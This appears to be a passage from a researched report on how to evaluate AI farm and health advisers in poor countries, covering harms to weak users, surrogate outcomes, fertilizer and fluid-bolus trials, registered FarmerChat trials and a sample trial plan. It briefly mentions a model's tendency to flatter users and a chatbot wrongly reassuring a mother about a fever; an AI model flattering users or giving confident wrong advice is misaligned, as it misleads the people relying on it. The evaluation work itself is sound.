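One argument for offering a service that helps most users but makes the weakest worse off is that the gains can outweigh the losses. In the earlier example, each winner gains $30 and each loser loses $6. With equal numbers of each, the service does more good than harm unless a dollar matters over five times as much to a loser as to a winner. If winners outnumber losers by four to one, it would have to matter over 20 times as much. Many of the winners are poor too, and withholding the service would deprive them of income. Otis and colleagues add that some groups do worse in many social and medical trials, and that participants in their own study could stop using the AI at any time.

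There is a case against an adviser that harms some of its users, even if its users gain overall. A woman who asks for help expects advice that is good for her, and a richer shopkeeper's larger gain does not make up for her loss. A small loss can also force someone with no savings to skip a meal or a clinic visit.

Being free to stop using the AI also does little to protect a user who cannot tell that it is leaving her worse off. Low performers in Kenya who used the AI sent it a median of nine messages, compared with eight for high performers, so they do not seem to have noticed the harm and given up.

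The case for the service is strongest when the losses are small and nobody can predict who will lose. It is much weaker when the operator knows which group is losing, as it would after a trial like the Kenyan one. The operator could then keep the service for those who gain, and either stop promoting it to the others or give them a version with fewer and cheaper suggestions. David Holtz, one of the Kenyan trial's researchers, told Columbia Business School that there is some evidence that human coaches can help people use AI advice, and that the adviser is "a few tweaks away" from probably benefiting the overwhelming majority. He may be right, but the operator should test those changes on the weakest businesses before offering them the adviser again.

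## Which outcomes should count

A trial of a farm adviser can end with better-informed farmers, more fertilizer sold, a slightly larger harvest and no detectable change in profit. Researchers have to decide which of these outcomes they will use to judge whether the service works before they see any results, because afterwards they will be tempted to choose the one that makes the service look best.

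For most services, the best outcome to measure is the user's net income or health. Net income here means the value of everything a household grows, including what it eats itself, minus what it spends to grow it.

### The case for income and health

The argument goes as follows:

1. Farmers and patients use an adviser, and governments pay for it, to make the users better off.
2. For most people who ask about crops, being better off mainly means having more money or food after costs. For most people who ask about an illness, it means recovering or staying well.
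3. Easier measures, such as knowledge or yield, can improve while income or health stays the same or gets worse.
4. A trial can measure income or health well enough to inform a decision.

Hardly anyone disputes that AI advice should benefit its users, and its promoters sometimes put a figure on the benefit. Stewart Collis, who works on digital farming at the Gates Foundation, forecasts that AI could raise productivity by 15% and incomes by up to 25%. In Africa, that might mean $160 to $170 more per farmer each season. These figures appear in 钱's *让非洲小农户用上中国大模型，现实吗？* (2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The article cites no trial for them, and a claim about income should be tested in a trial that measures income.

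The claim that users mainly want income and health is more debatable. A farmer who no longer has to walk half a day to the extension office is better off even if her harvest stays the same. In *Try before you buy*, the advice that farmers came to value more included market information, which may save them trouble as well as raise the prices they get. Other users may simply want to worry less.

These are real benefits, and researchers can measure them by asking people with and without the service the same questions. They can subtract any extra hours the advice requires from the time it saves, value the difference at the local wage, and add it to income. Worry is better reported separately, because bad advice can relieve it too, as when a chatbot wrongly tells a mother that her baby's fever is nothing serious.

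The usual objections to measuring income are that it depends on weather and supplies, and that measuring it is expensive, slow and imprecise. Weather affects both groups in a randomized trial alike, although a trial in one mild season provides little evidence of how the advice would work in a drought. Supply shortages may not be the developer's fault, but a ministry deciding whether to pay for the service needs to know if they cancel out its benefit.

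Whether a trial is too expensive depends on how many people the service would reach. A $500,000 trial is cheap for a service meant for two million farmers, because an unnoticed loss of $5 each would cost them $10 million. A service with 5,000 users is too small to justify such a trial, so its operators would have to rely on trials of similar services.

Imprecision is the hardest problem. After a fertilizer trial in Mali, Beaman, Karlan and colleagues (2013) concluded in *Profitability of Fertilizer* that the effect on profit was small compared with everything else that makes profits vary. They add that farmers may find it hard to see the effect on their own plots. A small effect amid so much variation makes a trial harder to run and users' opinions a poor replacement for one. When even a large trial would be too imprecise or too slow, researchers need an outcome they can measure earlier that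 can stand in for income or health.

### What a stand-in has to do

A surrogate outcome is an intermediate result that has been shown to predict the effect on the final outcome. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict condition for one in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). The surrogate must capture the whole relationship between the treatment and the final outcome. If S is the early result, Y the final outcome and T whether someone was offered the service, the condition is:

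P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

Once researchers know a farmer's early result, also knowing whether she was offered the service should not improve their prediction of her final outcome.

Vaccination comes close to meeting this condition, because the vaccine protects a child equally well whether or not the mother had a reminder call. Yield often fails to meet it. If a service persuades farmers to spend $30 more on fertilizer, they will earn $30 less than farmers without the service who harvest the same amount. Yield can fail the condition even when it is closely related to profit across a whole district.

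A treatment can improve a surrogate and still make the final outcome worse, even when a better surrogate improves that outcome. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) describes this as the "surrogate paradox". It can happen because the treatment also causes harm in another way, such as through debt, or because it improves the surrogate mainly for people who gain little from the improvement.

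*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule the paradox out:

1. People with better early results tend to have better final outcomes.
2. The service raises the share of people above every possible level of the early result, or at least never lowers it.
3. Among people with the same early result, those with the service do at least as well as those without it.

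Researchers can check the link between early and final results in older data, and the shift in early results in the trial itself. But to check whether people with the same early result do equally well with or without the service, they need final results for people who received it, which they had hoped to avoid collecting.

Even when an average shows the correct direction of an effect, it can hide harm to some people. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) shows that a treatment can harm some people even if it worsens nobody's surrogate measure, such as crop yield, and improving that measure harms nobody. For example, a service might lower no farmer's yield but still ruin the few who borrowed to follow its advice.

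### A farm measure: yield

In *How High are Rates of Return to Fertilizer?*, Duflo, Kremer and Robinson (2008) tested fertilizer on real farms in Busia, a poor district of western Kenya, over six seasons from July 2000. On each farm, staff measured out three adjacent plots of 30 square metres and randomly assigned the treatments among them. One plot was always farmed in the usual way, without fertilizer or improved seed. The staff weighed the maize at harvest.

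The table shows the average results. Doses are per planting hole, and the return is the farmer's gain or loss on money spent on inputs. The intervals are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Treatment | Increase in yield | Return over the season (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter teaspoon of fertilizer | 28% | +5% (−71% to 81%) |
| Half teaspoon | 48% | +36% (3% to 69%) |
| One teaspoon | 63% | −11% (−27% to 6%) |
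| Full official package, with improved seed | 91% | −39% (−59% to −19%) |

An evaluator who judged these options by yield would have ranked the official package first, but farmers who followed it would have lost 39 cents of every dollar they spent. The half teaspoon raised yields by about half as much as the official package and was the only treatment that was clearly profitable.

The returns would be lower still for farmers who sell at harvest, because Duflo and colleagues valued the maize at the high price it reaches just before the next harvest. They tested the official package only in the first two seasons, so differences between seasons may explain part of the gap between the package and the single teaspoon. But the package's loss is too large for those differences to change the conclusion about yield.

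Subtracting the cost of fertilizer from the value of the harvest would have given the right ranking in Busia, where farmers spent no more time weeding the fertilized plots, but it would not have been enough in Mali. J-PAL's *The Profitability of Fertilizer in Mali* reports that researchers gave free fertilizer to randomly chosen women who grew rice. The value of their output rose by 17% with half the recommended amount for a hectare and by 31% with the full amount, but the women also spent more on herbicide and hired labour. J-PAL writes that profits did not increase. Beaman and colleagues write more carefully that they found no evidence of an increase, which is the right wording for a study of only 383 farmers.

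Yield can stand in for profit when the advice doesn't change costs, which may be true of advice on the best week to sow. If the advice changes what people buy or how long they work, researchers have to record those costs too, and are then measuring something close to profit.

### A health measure: recovery from shock

Doctors in well-equipped hospitals treat shock, a dangerous failure of circulation, with a bolus, a large volume of fluid given quickly into a vein. The FEAST trial tested this on 3,141 severely ill children with fever and shock in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda. About two-thirds received a bolus, and the rest received fluid slowly.

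Maitland, George and colleagues (2013), in *Exploring mechanisms of excess mortality with early fluid resuscitation*, report that after an hour, shock had resolved in 43% of the children given a fluid bolus and 32% of the others. Within 48 hours, however, 10.5% of the children given a bolus had died, compared with 7.3% of the others. A researcher who measured only shock at one hour would have recommended the bolus.

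The trial also allows a direct check of Prentice's condition. If recovery from shock captured the whole effect of the bolus, children with the same result after an hour would have died equally often with or without a bolus. Among children still in shock, the risk of death was 1.67 times as high with a bolus (95% interval 1.23 to 2.28). Among those whose shock had resolved, it was 1.98 times as high, though the interval (0.94 to 4.17) is consistent with no difference. Some of this gap may be because the children who recovered without a bolus were less ill to begin with. Either way, recovery after an hour is a bad surrogate because it does not predict how the bolus affects survival.

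Researchers often judge clinical assistants by whether health workers follow guidelines. Before FEAST, an assistant that reminded doctors to give boluses would have improved adherence and brought more children out of shock within the hour, but the boluses would also have killed some of them. Following a guideline is a reasonable stand-in for health only if trials in similar patients and hospitals have shown that the guideline works.

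### Combining several early results

No single early result captures everything an adviser does, so economists sometimes combine several. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine data from a trial, which has early results but no final outcomes, with data from an older survey that has both. The people surveyed don't need to have used the service.

1. In the older survey, researchers work out how to predict the final outcome from the early results.
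2. They use that formula to predict the final outcome of everyone in the trial. The prediction is the surrogate index.
3. The difference in the average index between the two groups in the trial is the estimated effect on the final outcome.

Suppose a voice adviser increases the share of farmers who plant on time by 6 percentage points and the share who use a recommended seed by 4 points. In an older survey, planting on time is associated with $20 more income and using the seed with $15 more. The estimated income gain is 0.06 × $20 + 0.04 × $15, or $1.80 per farmer.

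The estimate is correct only if assignment in the trial is random, or as good as random after adjustment, the early results together meet Prentice's condition, and the link between early and final results is the same in the survey as in the trial. If the adviser also leads farmers to spend an average of $3 on useless pesticide, which the index omits, they actually lose an average of $1.20. The $20 may also be wrong if farmers who plant on time tend to own oxen and better land.

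Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them using data from three other sites. Their prediction from employment in the first six quarters came close to the programme's measured effect over nine years, and its standard error was 35% smaller. They acknowledge that people may doubt the key assumption in any single case, and propose a "library" of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies.

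The method has done less well in poorer countries. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, applied it to nine long-running trials in development economics. The index's standard errors were about half as large as those from the real long-term data, but it underestimated positive effects by an average of 0.05 standard deviations. That error would be minor for a programme with large effects, but it could hide most of the benefit of phone advice in Odisha, where the effects on farming practices were only 0.05 to 0.11 standard deviations. Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the index as a cautious lower estimate. This is risky for farm advice because the results left out of the index are often costs, and their omission makes the estimate too high.

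*A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach* (Fan, Manzanares and colleagues, 2026) calculates the range of effects that remain possible when Prentice's condition may not hold. Developers should publish such a range with any index they release. A library for farm advice would need several trials that measured planting, inputs, harvests and profits on the same farms, so the next few large trials should measure all four.

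### What registered trials will measure

Economists list their planned outcomes in the American Economic Association's (AEA) public registry before they have results. Primary outcomes are the ones a trial is mainly meant to test. The Kenyan trial in the table comes from *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025), the Ethiopian one from the AEA RCT Registry's 2026 entry *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia*, and the Nigerian one from *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty*. None of the three had published results by early December 2026.

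| Trial | Planned size | Primary outcomes | Secondary outcomes include | Due to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FarmerChat, Kenya | 600 villages, 3,000 farmers | Use of extension, knowledge and adoption, agency | Productivity, income, food security | March 2027 |
| FarmerChat, Ethiopia | 317 kebeles (villages), 2,600 farmers | Engagement with FarmerChat, knowledge, confidence, adoption, productivity | Food security, views of FarmerChat | January 2028 |
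| Risk-aware fertilizer advice, Nigeria | 240 villages, 1,680 households | Fertilizer investment, trust, satisfaction, agency, yield, gross margin | Chatbot engagement, understanding of risk | December 2027 |

According to the Kenyan entry's summary, the trial will assess yields and household income, but both are only secondary outcomes. The trial could therefore count as a success by its own criteria if farmers learned more but earned nothing extra. This choice is defensible because small income gains are hard to detect. If the standard deviation of income is 150% of the average, a trial with 1,500 farmers in each group can reliably detect a gain of about 15%, or a somewhat larger one after accounting for farmers being grouped by village. It would probably miss a gain of 4%. But it could detect or rule out an average gain of 25%, the top of Collis's forecast, so the income result deserves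 as much attention as the primary ones.

The Ethiopian trial lists engagement with FarmerChat first among its primary outcomes. This is a weak test because the comparison villages get no introduction to FarmerChat, so engagement will almost certainly be higher in the other villages. Productivity, also on the list, is a better outcome, but the smallest gain in farm revenue the trial can reliably detect is about 21% of the average, and revenue doesn't account for costs. Detecting a 4% gain would require a trial roughly 28 times as large.

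Adoption may also be harder to detect in Ethiopia than the entry suggests. The entry gives the smallest detectable effect on fertilizer use as 0.17 standard deviations, or 3.5 percentage points. But 45% of farmers there already use fertilizer, and at that rate 0.17 standard deviations of a yes-or-no answer is about 8.5 points. The researchers may have used a different measure, such as village averages. If they did not, the trial could easily miss an effect as small as the two-point gain from text messages in Kenya and Rwanda.

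The Nigerian trial comes closest to measuring what farmers gain, because it measures gross margin, which is revenue minus the cost of inputs. But all four of its groups have an AI chatbot. One group gets fertilizer advice with a single expected return, and the other three also hear how returns could vary. The trial can therefore show whether explaining risk helps, but not whether farmers do better with a chatbot than without one.

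*Adoption and Impacts of a Digital Information Technology* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026) describes a smaller pilot of Virtual Agronomist in 30 Ugandan villages, ten of which do not receive the tool. Its primary outcomes include yields and revenues, which is welcome after the developer's claim about profits, but 360 farmers are too few to measure a modest gain.

At the other extreme, researchers can measure some outcomes the same day. *Digital Advisory Channels for Women Farmers in Malawi* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026) tests digital advice without AI. In one session, women hear a short lesson about soil, answer questions and choose between real fertilizer and real sugar. This design suits a comparison of voice messages with an app. It can show whether advice makes women more likely to take the fertilizer, but the Busia example suggests that sugar may sometimes be the better choice.

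### When the model changes before the harvest

The Kenyan trial is due to last 19 months. Digital Green may replace the model behind FarmerChat several times in that period, so a developer can reasonably object that the results will apply to a product that no longer exists.

The objection holds for some findings. The share of unsafe answers, the errors in transcribing Swahili and the tendency to flatter are specific to one model, and sometimes to one set of instructions. A new version may fix these problems or introduce others. Developers should repeat these tests, which take days, before every release.

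Other findings are about people and places, and they stay valid much longer. A better model does not change whether a farmer has cash at planting time, whether she shares a phone with her husband or whether the shop stocks lime. It also does not change the return on a teaspoon of fertilizer. In the British study of medical chatbots, much of the loss came from details that users left out, and that will remain a problem for any model that does not prompt users for those details.

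Whether farmers can recognise a wrong answer depends on what they know and how the model phrases it, as the health workers in Rajasthan showed. A change in the model's voice or tone is therefore a reason to measure reliance again, even if the answers are just as accurate.

*Trials of Intervention Principles* (2015) proposes testing the principle behind a digital service instead of one fixed version. For a voice adviser, the principle might be that farmers can ask a question at any time and hear one recommendation from an approved library. The developer could then improve the speech recognition during the trial, but replacing the single recommendation with a list of five would make it a different service.

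**A group without the service.** If a random group of villages goes without the adviser while it changes, the comparison measures the benefit of the whole series of versions, which is what a ministry is buying. These villages keep whatever extension services they already had. Researchers can also add questions during a trial. According to an April 2026 change to the Kenyan trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, the researchers will randomly divide the 300 villages with FarmerChat into three groups of 100. Digital Green will introduce the app to more people in one group, users in another will meet to share experiences and give feedback, and the third will get nothing further. The cleanest test of the original service will then compare the third group with the 300 villages without FarmerChat, with a standard error about 41% larger than if all 300 villages on each side were compared.

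A service that cannot start everywhere at once can stagger its rollout, using a lottery to decide which villages start first. The villages still waiting serve as the comparison, as they did when Cole and colleagues randomized the rollout in Odisha. No village is refused permanently, so the design is easier to defend to local officials. But the wait has to cover at least one full harvest, and the comparison ends when the last village joins.

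In a random comparison of versions, everyone gets the adviser, and chance decides which version answers. Ceballos, Chugh and Kramer used a large trial to compare personalized crop advice, based on farmers' pictures, with generic advice, and found no significant improvement in farming outcomes. That result could save a developer a lot of work. Such tests can be quick. Detecting a rise from 60% to 65% in the share of callers who can repeat the advice correctly takes about 1,500 callers per version. But Athey and colleagues quote technology companies complaining that most of their experiments last two weeks or less, although the companies care about long-term effects. A quick test can show which of two versions is clearer, but not whether either is better than no adviser. The full-scale version of the Kenyan WhatsApp trial described by J-PAL will be more complete, comparing no AI, AI advice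 alone, and AI advice that also helps farmers coordinate with suppliers.

**Rules for stopping early.** According to *Management of severe paediatric malaria in resource-limited settings*, the committee monitoring the FEAST data stopped the trial for safety after 3,141 of a planned 3,600 children had enrolled. The bolus would probably have killed about 10 of the remaining 459 had they been enrolled too. The people who check results during a trial should be independent of the developer and follow a stopping rule written in advance. If they check five times and apply the usual 5% standard each time, they have about a 14% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect, so early checks need a stricter standard. It makes sense to accept more false alarms about harm than about benefit, partly because stopping early for benefit tends to exaggerate the gain.

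### A plan for an imagined voice adviser

Suppose a ministry wants to offer a voice adviser to maize and bean farmers in a district where half of them cannot read a simple sentence. It picks 600 villages and 20 farmers in each. It gives the adviser to 300 villages chosen by lottery and the other 300 go without, so each group has 6,000 farmers. The trial lasts two main seasons. The numbers below are invented but realistic.

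The main outcome is net crop income per season, averaged over the two seasons. Interviewers ask every farmer the same questions about harvests, sales, food kept for the family, inputs, hired labour and interest on loans. They also record hours of family work, so researchers can check whether extra income came from working longer hours. Average income is $200, with a standard deviation of $200, and 3% of the variation lies between villages.

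1. With 20 farmers per village, the effective sample is 6,000 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.03), or about 3,820 per group.
2. Rearranging the formula for sample size, the smallest gain the trial can reliably detect is 4 × 100% ÷ √3,820, or about 6.5%.
3. That is $13 a season. The 95% interval will extend about 4.5 percentage points on each side of the estimate.

A smaller gain would still justify a service that costs a dollar or two per farmer, so the ministry should not close the adviser merely because the gain is not statistically significant. It should not announce a gain either.

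| Measure | How the researchers obtain it | What the ministry commits to in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Main outcome | Net crop income in both groups | Judge the service by this result and its interval |
| Serious harm | Share of farmers who lose over half their crop in either season | Expand only if the interval rules out an increase of 2 percentage points or more |
| Following right and wrong advice | Practice cases with 400 farmers | Publish both rates, and change the adviser if farmers follow more than 20% of wrong advice |
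| Farmers who cannot read | The main outcome and serious harm, for this group alone | Investigate any estimated loss, even if it could be due to chance |
| Usage | Call logs | Use it only to explain the other results |

If about 15% of farmers normally lose over half their crop, the interval for serious harm will extend about 1.6 points on each side of the estimate. An adviser that makes no difference will usually meet the 2-point limit, while one that raises the rate of serious losses by 2 points will almost always fail. Since gains for some farmers can cancel out losses for others, experts also review a sample of answers, mostly about pesticides and doses, and staff phone anyone who received an unsafe one. After a confirmed poisoning or ruined field, the service suspends all answers on that subject until the developer has fixed the cause. An independent committee looks at the harvest data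 once, after the first season, and pauses the service if serious losses are clearly higher with it than without it.

For the reliance test, each of the 400 farmers examines five real crop problems. For each problem, she says what she would do, asks the adviser, and says again what she would do. An agronomist decides on the actual treatment and explains any wrong answer from the adviser before the farmer leaves. If 10% of the adviser's 2,000 answers are wrong, the researchers can observe 200 responses to wrong advice. A measured rate of reliance on wrong advice of 20% would have a confidence interval of about 14% to 26%, or a little wider because each farmer contributes several answers.

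Each group includes 3,000 farmers who cannot read, which is enough to detect a gain of about 8% among them. Interviewers identify them by asking everyone to read a sentence aloud, because years of schooling are a poor measure of literacy.

The developer may update the model during the trial if each new version first passes a test on the same set of recorded questions and the logs include which version gave each answer. After the two seasons, 240 of the comparison villages get the adviser. The other 60, chosen by lottery, wait another year so that the ministry can check whether later versions still help.

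Suppose the income gain is 4%, with an interval from −0.5% to 8.5%, and serious losses fall slightly. Among farmers who cannot read, however, income is 1% lower, with an interval from −7% to 5%. The adviser has passed the limit on serious harm and has probably raised income on average, but the estimated loss triggers an investigation. These farmers called as often as the others, according to the logs, so access is not the problem. In follow-up calls, most of them could not repeat the dose they had heard. The developer shortens the replies and has the adviser say each dose twice, and the ministry compares the old and new versions in a randomized trial before offering the service to the rest of the district.
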